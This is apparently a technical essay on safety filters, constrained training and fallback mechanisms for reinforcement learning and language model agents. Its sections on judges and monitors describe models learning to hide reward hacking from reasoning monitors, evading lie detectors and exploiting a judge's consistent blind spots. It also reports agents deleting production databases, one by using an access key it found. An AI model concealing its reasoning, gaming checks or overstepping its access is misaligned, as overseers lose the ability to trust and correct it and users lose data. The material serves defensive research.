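A budget of 0.01 failures per task permits about 100 failures in 10,000 tasks, and they needn't be spread evenly. If 1% of tasks are of a particular kind, a policy that fails at all of them and never fails elsewhere meets the budget exactly. Training may even favour such a policy, because a policy earns the most reward by using up its permitted failures on the tasks where each failure adds the most reward.

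A much smaller failure budget is hard to train with. A budget of 0.0001 allows one failure in 10,000 tasks, so the failures that are supposed to raise the penalty would rarely occur during training. It would take about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was within the budget.

Some methods constrain something other than the expected total cost. Oh and colleagues mention limits on the expected cost of each step and on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst runs. If that average must be at most 0.01 over the worst 5% of tasks, the agent may still fail in 0.05% of all tasks, or about five in 10,000. This is much stricter than the same limit on the overall average.

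Oh and colleagues instead require the probability of failure to be exactly zero at every step of every run. They describe this as the limiting case of a constrained process in which the budget is zero or the penalty for failure is infinite. No finite penalty is high enough for every problem of this kind. In the file-copying example, any penalty above 300 files rules out the hasty policy. If that policy overflowed the disk only once in a million tasks, the penalty would need to exceed 15 million files.

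A penalty also does little to prevent failures early in training, because the agent has to incur penalties before it can learn to avoid them. Krasowski and colleagues point out that such methods are often unsafe at first and offer no formal guarantee later. But they don't need a model of the world, so they suit tasks in which mistakes do little damage.

### Training with a perfect filter

In filtered training, Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment and call the result a filtered Markov decision process. The agent may propose any action, the filter determines which action runs, and the agent receives the reward for the action that ran. The agent needs no information about the filter.

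Their theorem has three parts:

- During training, the system never leaves the safe set, whatever the agent proposes.
- Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges in the filtered environment.
- If a policy is within ε of the best possible score in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe score.

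The third part follows from comparing the two sets of policies. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which a perfect filter leaves unchanged, so it scores the same with or without the filter. Only safe actions can run in the filtered environment, so no policy there can score higher than the best safe policy. The two best scores are therefore equal.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

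- The safe set isn't empty, and every training run starts inside it.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect, in the sense defined earlier.

The choice of safe action to substitute doesn't affect the best achievable score, because the best policy never triggers a substitution. The choice can still affect how easily the agent learns. Engineers can reuse one filter for many tasks, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

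The assumption of a perfect filter is very hard to meet for a language model agent. To pass exactly the safe actions, the filter needs all the information about the current state that affects safety, and real filters receive only part of it. The assumption that the filter doesn't change also fails if the developer keeps updating it during training.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In one, a car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

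The car's observations had more than 40 dimensions, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. They built two filters from the networks. The value-based filter used the network's safety estimate directly. The rollout-based filter was a predictive filter like the one described earlier, with a learned fallback and standing still as a known safe state.

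These filters were compared with constrained policy optimisation and with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic had no explicit constraint, but a violation ended the episode, so the agent lost any reward it could still have earned. Each method was trained five times.

| Method | Violations during training | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | As good as the others on the goal task, best on the circle |
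| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either method without a filter | About the same as soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Most on the circle task | About the same as the value-based filter |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Most on the goal task | Much lower after the same number of steps |

With more training, constrained policy optimisation caught up on the goal task. On the circle task, it performed about as well as the value-based filter but worse than the rollout-based one.

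The rollout-based filter also made learning faster on the circle task. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because high rewards require high speed near the wall, so an unfiltered agent spends many attempts crashing. On the goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the filter saved less time.

These results show that a filter needn't reduce performance, but they don't fully test the theorem. Neither filter was perfect, and nobody knows the best safe score for these tasks, so the comparison was only with other algorithms. The conditions also favoured the rollout-based filter, because it predicted outcomes by simulation and the car itself drove in a simulator.

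### What a late filter costs on the disk

An agent can perform worse when the filter is added only at deployment. In the disk example, suppose the agent trained with unlimited space and learned to propose an uncompressed copy at every step, because that moves the most files. The filter allows the copy when the disk is at most 66% full and otherwise runs clean-up.

One uncompressed copy raises disk use, d, from 64 to 88. Four clean-ups then lower it by 6 each, back to 64. The agent moves 3 files in 5 steps, or 0.6 files per step.

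A policy chosen with the limit in view uses compressed copies instead. Three copies raise disk use from d = 60 to 90, and five clean-ups bring it back to 60. This moves 6 files in 8 steps, or 0.75 per step, which is 25% more than with filtering. Both arrangements always keep the disk within its limit.

No safe policy can do better than 0.75 in the long run. We can see why by subtracting one-eighth of a file from the agent's score for each percentage point of disk space it fills, and adding the same amount for each point it frees. This weights disk space in the same way that a Lagrange multiplier weights cost.

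| Action | Files moved | Charge for disk space | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed copy | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Halt | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clean-up | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

No action has a net value above 0.75. The disk level can't keep rising, so the charges and credits nearly cancel over a long run. The average number of files moved therefore can't exceed 0.75 per step. The uncompressed copy seemed best in training only because training didn't charge for disk space.

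The same agent does much worse with a projection filter, which runs the safe action closest to the proposal, measured as before by net change in d. At 88, only clean-up is safe, so the disk goes to 82. At 82, halt and clean-up are both safe, and halt is closer to the uncompressed copy the agent proposes. The filter halts twice, taking the disk to 90, then cleans up (84), halts (88) and cleans up again (82). It then repeats this cycle, and the agent never copies another file. Making the smallest change to the proposal at each step can therefore be the worst choice over a whole task.

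Training with either filter in the loop could fix this, because the agent would see what its proposals led to. It could then learn to propose compressed copies and clean-ups itself and reach 0.75.

The filter doesn't have to be perfect for that. The stricter filter that keeps the disk at 50% or below still lets the agent make compressed copies from 20% up to 50% and then run five clean-ups, which gives the same long-run rate. At one-eighth of a file per point, the 40 points of lost space reduce the total by about five files, however long the task lasts. But if a filter permits no copies, training can't recover anything.

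### When different proposals have the same result

Filtered training also creates a learning problem. At d = 88, the filter runs clean-up whatever the agent proposes, so the agent has no reason to prefer one proposal over another. This is harmless while the filter is in place, but if the agent happens to settle on proposing an uncompressed copy at 88, the disk will overflow the first time d reaches 88 without the filter. The quadrotor controller described earlier may have come to depend on its filter in a similar way.

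Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing, and it is more serious when actions are continuous. When the robot is 4 metres from a wall, the filter allows at most 2 metres per second, so it turns proposals of 3, 4 and 6 into 2. Suppose the best speed for the task is 1.5. Many learning algorithms make small changes to a proposal and keep those that help. If the agent currently proposes 6, trying 5.9 makes no difference because the filter still turns it into 2, so the algorithm has no indication that the agent should go slower.

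A developer can account for the filter in two ways during training. One is to treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about it only from the results of its proposals. Actor-critic algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward each proposal will bring. A perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so its estimates would be flat across those proposals and give the agent no guidance where it needs it.

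If the filter instead counts as part of the policy, the training algorithm calculates how the executed action depends on the proposal and passes the result back to the agent's network. But moving the proposal from 6 to 5.9 again leaves the executed speed at 2, so the derivative is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter is inside the policy or in the environment. For some algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, each training update is also identical. The filter's placement matters for algorithms that produce a single action in each state. If the filter is inside the policy, the zero derivative is exact and always affects learning. If it is in the environment, the critic is only an estimate, and its errors can leave enough slope for the agent to keep improving.

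The two versions were compared on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With an algorithm that produces definite actions, they performed about equally well on the pendulum. Counting the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on the other three tasks, and some runs of the other version never converged.

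A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)².

With w = 1, the robot that proposes a speed of 6 and runs at 2 gets a penalty of 16. Proposing 5.9 reduces the penalty to 15.21, so training now favours lower proposed speeds. Once the robot proposes 2 or less, the penalty is zero and the task reward can guide it to 1.5.

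When the filter is part of the policy, developers often add a similar penalty term directly to the training loss. This term covers only the current step and moves proposed actions only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to estimate future penalties. In their example, this let the policy reach actions well inside the safe set.

With such additions, at least one version with the filter inside the policy always matched or beat the penalised environment version, but these versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For most tool calls, the filter can't go inside the policy because a training algorithm can't differentiate through a shell command or an outside approval service, so the filter has to be treated as part of the environment.

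### Penalising interventions

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithm set-ups with ten training runs each. All the filtered agents stayed safe throughout, while the unfiltered ones still broke the limits after their training had levelled off.

On the quadrotor, replacing an unsafe proposal with a random safe action gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. This is perhaps surprising, since projection stays closer to the agent's proposal. But Krasowski and colleagues found that moving a proposal to the edge of the safe actions often leaves few safe actions at the next step. The projection filter for the disk has the same problem, since it keeps the disk so full that no copy is safe. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection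 program without a solution.

They also varied what the agent learned from when the filter intervened:

| The agent learns from | Result |
|---|---|
| Its own proposal and the reward for the action that ran | Worked much better with replacement than with projection |
| The same, minus a penalty for the intervention | Highest reward and fewest interventions with both |
| The action that ran and its reward | Helped projection but hurt replacement |
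| Both of the last two | Helped projection but hurt replacement |

With a simple constant penalty, filtered agents even did better on average than unfiltered ones. When the filter replaces an action, learning from the one that ran can cause trouble because some algorithms are designed for data from the agent's own policy, and a random replacement may be an action the agent would hardly ever have chosen.

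With a perfect filter, a penalty on interventions doesn't lower the best safe policy's score, because that policy never triggers an intervention. But the penalty can still affect an agent that chooses actions partly at random. If the best action is at the edge of the safe set, small random variations will often make it unsafe, so the penalty encourages the agent to stay further from the edge. This may be one reason penalties slightly reduced performance for the random-action algorithm in Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles.

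Krasowski and colleagues also found that large penalties made the algorithm that produces definite actions perform much worse on their pendulum task. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, and that an agent may learn to game the penalty.

### When training finds the filter's mistakes

With a perfect filter, an agent that avoids interventions also avoids harm. But when a judge makes mistakes, the agent can also avoid an intervention by finding a harmful action that the judge misses.

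The convergence part of Oh and colleagues' theorem is then a problem for the developer. With an imperfect filter that never changes, the agent still faces an ordinary learning problem, and a good algorithm will move towards the best policy for that problem. If a harmful action passes the filter and earns more reward than any safe one, the best policy uses it. The nearest-unblocked argument applies here too, except that the search happens through training over many tasks.

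A judge's average miss rate is a poor predictor of whether this will happen. Suppose an agent can finish a task safely for an average reward of 0.6, or take a harmful shortcut that earns 1 if it runs and nothing if the judge blocks it. The shortcut has 20 variants, and the judge misses 5% of attempts when the agent picks a variant at random.

| How the judge makes its errors | Expected reward of the best variant | What training favours |
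|---|---|---|
| It misses each variant 5% of the time | 0.05 | The safe method |
| It always misses one variant and always catches the other 19 | 1 | The variant it misses |

Before training, if the agent tries a random variant in 10% of tasks, harm occurs in 0.5% of tasks with either judge. After training, harm almost disappears with the first judge and occurs in almost every task with the second.

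A penalty for interventions doesn't solve this. If each block subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, a shortcut that the first judge would miss 5% of the time is worth −0.9 instead of 0.05. But the variant that the second judge always misses is still worth 1, because the penalty applies only when a judge blocks something. The clustered failures in Anthropic's attack tests suggest that real judges may be more like the second judge than their average miss rates imply.

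The agent might never find the missed variant during training. It also has less reason to use that variant if the harm reduces its reward. In Oh and colleagues' tests, soft actor-critic learned to crash less often because a crash ended the episode. An overflowing disk would similarly stop the copying. But an agent that leaks a file or deletes audit logs may still complete its task and earn the full reward.

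Training also makes an earlier calibration out of date. A threshold based on the old agent's violations is reliable only if new violations come from the same distribution, and training changes that distribution. A developer therefore has to recalibrate with the trained agent, ideally using a method of detecting harm that wasn't used in training.

Baheri and Wei's bound needs no such update, because it already covers every agent behind the shield. But training gives the agent many chances to find errors in the shield's model of the tools.

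### Training against a model's written reasoning

Some judges read the reasoning a language model writes before it acts. This can reveal an intention that the action alone would not. But if a penalty depends on that reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty by changing what it writes without changing its actions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which this appears to have happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and none of its results went into a production model.

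Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who watched only the terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

These figures suggest that the model mentioned its hacks much less often without hacking less. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor reading the reasoning could therefore still have found most of the hacks, but it would have missed about four times as many as before.

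Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. In the comparison run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run and one comparison.

OpenAI researchers had found a similar effect in deliberate experiments. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a coding agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in the agent's reasoning. With enough training, the agent stopped revealing its intention to cheat but still cheated often.

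Training a model against a monitor doesn't always teach it to evade the monitor. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave trained models using lie detectors. With one method, which explores new answers during training, models could learn to evade the detector and deceive in over 85% of cases. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Another method, which learned from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

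These results fit the example with 20 variants. Training is more dangerous when the judge has consistent blind spots and the agent explores widely enough to find them. Improving the judge and limiting how far training can move the policy both help.

How well a model can control its own reasoning may matter too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability, which didn't exist when the model was released. A model with more control could probably learn to leave out incriminating details more easily, though the benchmark doesn't test whether it would.

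A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some monitors out of training. If the agent never receives a reward or penalty based on a monitor's verdict, training does not directly reward evading that monitor. This protection is incomplete, because a monitor with the same blind spots as the training judge will miss the same actions. Choosing between trained models by a monitor's score also restores some of the pressure to evade it, since the developer is then likely to keep a model that the monitor misjudges.

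### Constrained training for language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied constrained optimisation to chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Ordinary RLHF often combines helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score. Dai and colleagues had people judge the two separately, then trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. A Lagrange multiplier adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

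"Safe RLHF" (Dai et al., 2023) trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters to be helpful while keeping its predicted harm under a limit. After three rounds, the chatbot was both more helpful and less harmful. But the limit applied to the average predicted harm, and harmless answers had scores below zero, so many of them could offset a few very harmful ones. The method also relied on a learned model of harm, whose errors the chatbot could learn to exploit. And since the chatbot had no tools, the experiment didn't test whether the method prevents harmful actions.

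Cao and colleagues propose a Lagrange multiplier for a different constraint on agents, the number of tokens they may use on a task. The multiplier sets a penalty per token, which stays near zero while plenty of the budget remains, so the agent can reason at length. As the agent approaches the limit, the penalty rises and the agent favours shorter reasoning and immediate action. The penalty alone doesn't enforce a hard limit, but a program can count tokens exactly and stop the agent at the limit. That makes a token budget a much easier constraint to enforce than avoiding harm.

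They also propose training agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing tasks and for good intermediate reasoning. A developer could combine this with their projection method by masking forbidden actions throughout training. The agent would then learn to plan around the mask, which could prevent endless cycles like the one on the disk, where the mask was added after training.

Such a mask would meet the conditions of Oh and colleagues' theorem only if it permitted every safe action and no others. It can do this for a rule such as "never write to this database" if the permissions are simple and the runtime can recognise every write. The disk example showed that a mask that tests only the action can't always separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Training could still teach the agent when to clean up the disk, but the mask wouldn't guarantee that the agent learned this.

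Oh and colleagues also cite evidence that training reasoning models for safety can reduce their reasoning ability, at least when the safety training is a separate, later stage. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best policy the agent could learn, not the side effects of changing a particular network. So a developer who trains a language model behind a filter still has to measure its harm rate and its performance on ordinary tasks, with the filter running as it will at deployment.

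## Whether language model agents have a fallback that can recover

A filter that refuses an agent's action has to run something else instead, whether or not the agent was trained with the constraint. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on a fallback policy, even if its designers don't describe it that way. The guarantees from control theory hold only if this fallback works from every state the filter lets the agent enter. Many robots have an obvious fallback, such as braking to a stop, but an agent that edits databases and sends emails often doesn't, and for some of its actions no fallback exists.

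### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers kept trusted controllers in reserve long before language models existed. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets a factory try new control software on running equipment without having to trust it.

Simplex sorts the equipment's states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are the ones the application needs, and hazardous states are everything in between. If the new software takes the equipment out of its operational states, a safety unit takes over. The new software can reach the rest of the system only through this unit, so it can't bypass the unit. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to insert bugs into a program balancing an inverted pendulum.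 They report that these changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

The safety unit is optional, and Sha and colleagues intend it for equipment that isn't fail-safe, meaning equipment that can do damage when its control fails. If switching off is always safe, a second controller is unnecessary. Whether halting is enough for a language model agent likewise depends on whether stopping it is always safe.

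The Boeing 777 uses this principle, as Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and hard to verify. A simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had by then flown for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

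Sha also gives an example from ordinary software, in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast program first, check that its output is in order, and run the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. This works because a wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but never delete or change them, so the slow program still has everything it needs however badly the fast one fails. Many tool calls lack this property. For example, a deletion can destroy the information that a fallback would need.

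### Model predictive shielding

Simplex needs a way to tell whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) makes this check with a predictive filter like those described earlier. The filter lets the learned policy act only when a simulation shows that a backup policy could still bring the robot to a state that is safe indefinitely.

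The backup has two parts. For a running robot, a recovery policy brings it to a stop and an equilibrium policy then keeps it standing. Without the recovery policy, the shield could only permit states in which the robot is already at rest, so the robot would never move. The robot doesn't have to stop completely each time the backup takes over, because control returns to the learned policy as soon as that is safe.

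The recovery policy can be an unverified neural network. The shield uses it only where a simulation has just shown that it works, so a poor recovery policy makes the robot more cautious but not less safe. Bastani proves that a robot that starts in one of the indefinitely safe states never fails, assuming that the simulation is exact and the obstacles' positions are known.

Later versions relax the first assumption. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) allows for random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model of the system and accepts states from which the backup recovers with high probability, so the accepted risks add up over the run.

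### What a fallback needs

Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component, that it runs in time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. Together with Bastani's safe end states, this gives four requirements for an agent's fallback:

- It is available in every state that the filter lets the agent enter.
- It acts fast enough to prevent the failure.
- The agent can't disable it, alter it or use up what it needs.
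- It leads to a state that is known to be safe and to stay safe.

Halting fails the last requirement in the disk example. Halting at d = 88 lets the disk fill to 92, 96, 100 and then 104, so it overflows on the fourth step. Clean-up reduces it to 82 and then 76.

Speed matters more than those four steps suggest. After a single halt the disk is at 92, where clean-up no longer works, so the filter has to start clean-up immediately. In general, it can wait k steps only if

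d + 4k ≤ 90.

That allows two steps of delay at d = 82 and five at d = 70.

The disk example also shows why an independent fallback is valuable. Clean-up stops working above 90 because it needs scratch space on the disk that the agent is filling. If it used a different disk, it would work up to 100, and the agent could safely make a compressed copy at 90. Giving the fallback its own resources would therefore make the agent more useful as well as safer. If the agent could edit the clean-up script, the filter might approve an action after simulating an outdated version of the script.

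### Learning to recover

Pandya and colleagues trained a fallback for language model agents instead of designing one by hand. Their guard, ReGuard, is a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation, estimates whether an action will lead to failure, and proposes a safer one if necessary.

As in reachability analysis, training starts from a margin m(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The guard learns a value Q(z, a) for each action a, where z is its internal representation of the text:

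Q(z, a) = (1 − κ)·m(s′) + κ·min{ m(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

Here s′ and z′ are the next state and its representation, and κ is a discount factor, set to 0.99. With κ close to 1, Q approximates the smallest future margin, as V does in reachability analysis. A car that will pass an obstacle at 0.2 metres gets a value of about 0.2, while a negative value predicts a crash. The recovery action is the one with the highest value, so the same calculation provides both the monitor and the fallback.

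In the driving test, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles and stay on the road. At each step, the guard chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. For this test, Pandya and colleagues extended the formula to reward reaching the goal. They first let each guard do all the driving.

| What chose the steering | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
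| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The table is good evidence that a small model can learn to recover from text descriptions, but it is weak evidence of how today's best models would drive.

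ReGuard's estimates also had a serious weakness. Its monitor detected only 56% of the actions that led to states from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail, and approved the other 44%. The monitor's values were close to those of the controller with the exact state, so it had learned fairly well what a better controller could do, but the filter has to rely on ReGuard's own policy. Simulating that policy before each action, as Bastani's shield does, would catch these errors if the simulation were accurate.

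### Comparison with a guard that can only stop

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for several language models driving the car. They compared it with a guard modelled on Llama Guard and trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This guard had no recovery policy and could only stop.

The stopping guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because a stop ended the simulation. The simulated car moves at constant speed, so a real guard would have no way to stop it. The stopping guard's success rate was no higher than that of the unfiltered models. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every driver, although Pandya and colleagues trained it only once.

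Adding a recovery policy to the stopping guard helped little. One such policy, which had learned from the exact-state controller, reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove alone. But the guard checked only one step ahead, so it often switched to this policy when a crash was already unavoidable.

### Shopping and driver advice

In the shopping test, the guard had to bring an online cart under a $50 budget before checkout, and it could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o, which had no special training. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the tie suggests that a general model can sometimes work out a recovery without special training when the task is familiar and the effects of each action are obvious.

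In the third test, the guard played a passenger advising a driver, who was played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only if it predicted trouble, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who followed advice only when it sounded urgent, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. However, Pandya and colleagues gave the guard the correct steering action, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action itself.

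Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. A simulator for a car or a shopping cart is easy to write, but an agent that answers customers' complaints would need one that predicts how people react to its emails. The guard also learns a single definition of failure, so a user with different limits would need a new guard.

### Halting and asking again

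*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a tool-using agent acts on two kinds of state, its own context and the outside world. A developer can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part of the transcript, but can roll back the outside world only in part, depending on what the agent did. After a rollback of its context, the agent may have no record of an email that the recipient has already read.

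Halting leaves the world as it is, which is fine for most work on a code repository but worse in the middle of a task. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then can't book a car. If it halts there, the user has paid for a trip that can't go ahead.

Refusing an action and asking the agent for another has the same effect on the world as halting for a step. It often lets the agent finish its task, as it did for the middle-sized model in the file-system sandbox. But it isn't an independent fallback, because the replacement comes from the same agent that just proposed something unsafe. A designer who needs a guarantee has to add another fallback in case the agent never proposes an acceptable action.

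### Restoring a snapshot

For code, the usual fallback is version control, which can restore any saved version of the tracked files. But a coding agent also changes things that a record of source changes doesn't capture. *Returning to Development States* (2026) lists installed packages, databases, configuration and running services. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that restoring only the files can also leave running programs in a state that doesn't match them.

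A snapshot of the whole virtual machine avoids this problem and is quick enough for many uses. According to *DeltaBox*, one common system typically takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore it. A designer still has to choose which snapshot to restore, because a recent one isn't necessarily safe. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that a technically consistent snapshot can contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions.

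Snapshots are less suitable for a database that other people use. If a shop restores an hour-old copy to undo one bad command, it also loses an hour of orders. Restoring the agent itself can cause new harm, because it may repeat actions it no longer has a record of. For example, an agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies such duplicate actions as a failure that follows restarts.

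### Compensating for an action

Compensation undoes an action with a second one, such as cancelling a flight after booking it. The second action often needs information that the first one destroys. After an agent drops a database, for instance, no command can reconstruct its contents. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore splits each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a full copy of a database that is about to be dropped. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it.

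Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, logs every tool call and the call that would reverse it. If a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed steps. The hardest test required three flight bookings, of which the third always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, while two versions of an ordinary agent never did. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed in all three runs. These samples are far too small to rank the models, but they show that a compensation system can fail even when every step has an obvious reverse.

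When RAC finds no way to reverse a tool call, it treats the call as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This default is dangerous in a safety mechanism because the calls that can't be reversed include the ones that matter most. For example, RAC would treat sending an email as harmless because it can't be undone.

Undoing an action also gets harder once others have acted on its result. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that one agent's rollback may then need coordination with other agents. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined offered any kind of rollback.

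### Handing over to a person

A person can judge cases that no program covers, but only if there is time. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted about 466 files per second. At that rate, someone who took ten seconds to notice and react would have lost about 4,700 files.

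Handing over to a person before a risky action is much more promising, but an agent can score well this way while doing little of the work. Perera and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark that counts a justified transfer to a person as a success. On its telecom tasks, a planning system called SagaLLM scored 100% but completed 2% of them, while RAC scored 99% and completed 99%. If an agent hands over nearly everything, its safety depends on having enough people to do the work.

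### Backups that the agent can reach

In most reported cases of agents deleting live data, recovery depended on whether there was a copy the agent couldn't reach. In November 2026, law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't delete them.

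Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the company in Mallett's account fared worse, losing its backups along with its production database. The agent, which ran on a Claude Opus model, found an access key in the code it was scanning and used it to delete the database. A fallback that relied on those backups would have looked adequate in every test until the agent found the key.

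A backup that an agent can't reach can still be out of date or incomplete. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that backups restored only part of the data.

In the case of the 48,000 files, Cross reports that the user had told the agent to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another. A filter that checked only the path in each command could have made the same mistake. A snapshot of the real files would have helped whatever the cause, which is a major advantage of recovery over prediction.

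These are individual stories, some from minor outlets, and they don't show how often agents do such damage. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases that involved no attacker. But Cyera sells protection against this problem, and we can't calculate a rate from its count without the total number of agent runs.

### Which fallback works where

The table applies the four requirements to six kinds of work. Halting and refusing share a column because both leave the world as it is.

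| Kind of work | Halt, or refuse and ask again | Restore a snapshot | Compensate | Hand over to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code under version control | Usually safe | Good for tracked files; other changes need a full snapshot | Reverse the change | Good, since code can usually wait |
| Databases | Safe between operations, but may leave a job half done | Good if the agent can't reach the copy, but loses later entries | Good if the old values were saved | Too slow to interrupt a deletion |
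| Payments | Safe before payment, unless a deadline passes | Doesn't bring money back | A refund, if the recipient or bank agrees | Good before payment, uncertain after |
| Sent messages | Safe before sending | Doesn't reach the recipient's copy | Only a correction or apology | Good before sending only |
| Web accounts | Usually safe, but a half-finished change may remain | Only if the site offers it | Depends on the site; many orders can be cancelled | May need the site's own staff |
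| Physical devices | Safe only if the device is safe at rest | Resets the software, not the damage | Reversing a movement may not repair anything | Often too slow |

Coding agents come closest to the robot that can always brake. They do most of their work in an environment that the developer controls and can save, and little goes wrong while they wait. Agents that send messages are furthest from it, because a fallback is useful only if it acts before they send anything.

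### A verified gatekeeper

Some researchers want to bring the full control-theoretic design to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The British research agency ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. In the programme's design, a gatekeeper lets a capable AI act only within verified limits, and a backup controller takes over if those limits no longer hold. This is close to Simplex, with a powerful AI in place of the new factory software.

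The main objection is that nobody can model open-ended settings well enough. A proof covers only what the world model contains, and a capable AI may act through people, markets or software that the model describes badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey learned world models in *Towards Safe World Models* and identify several ways they can fail. Errors can accumulate over long predictions, and a planner that searches for the best outcome can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model can also contain everything needed for the task but leave out facts that matter for safety.

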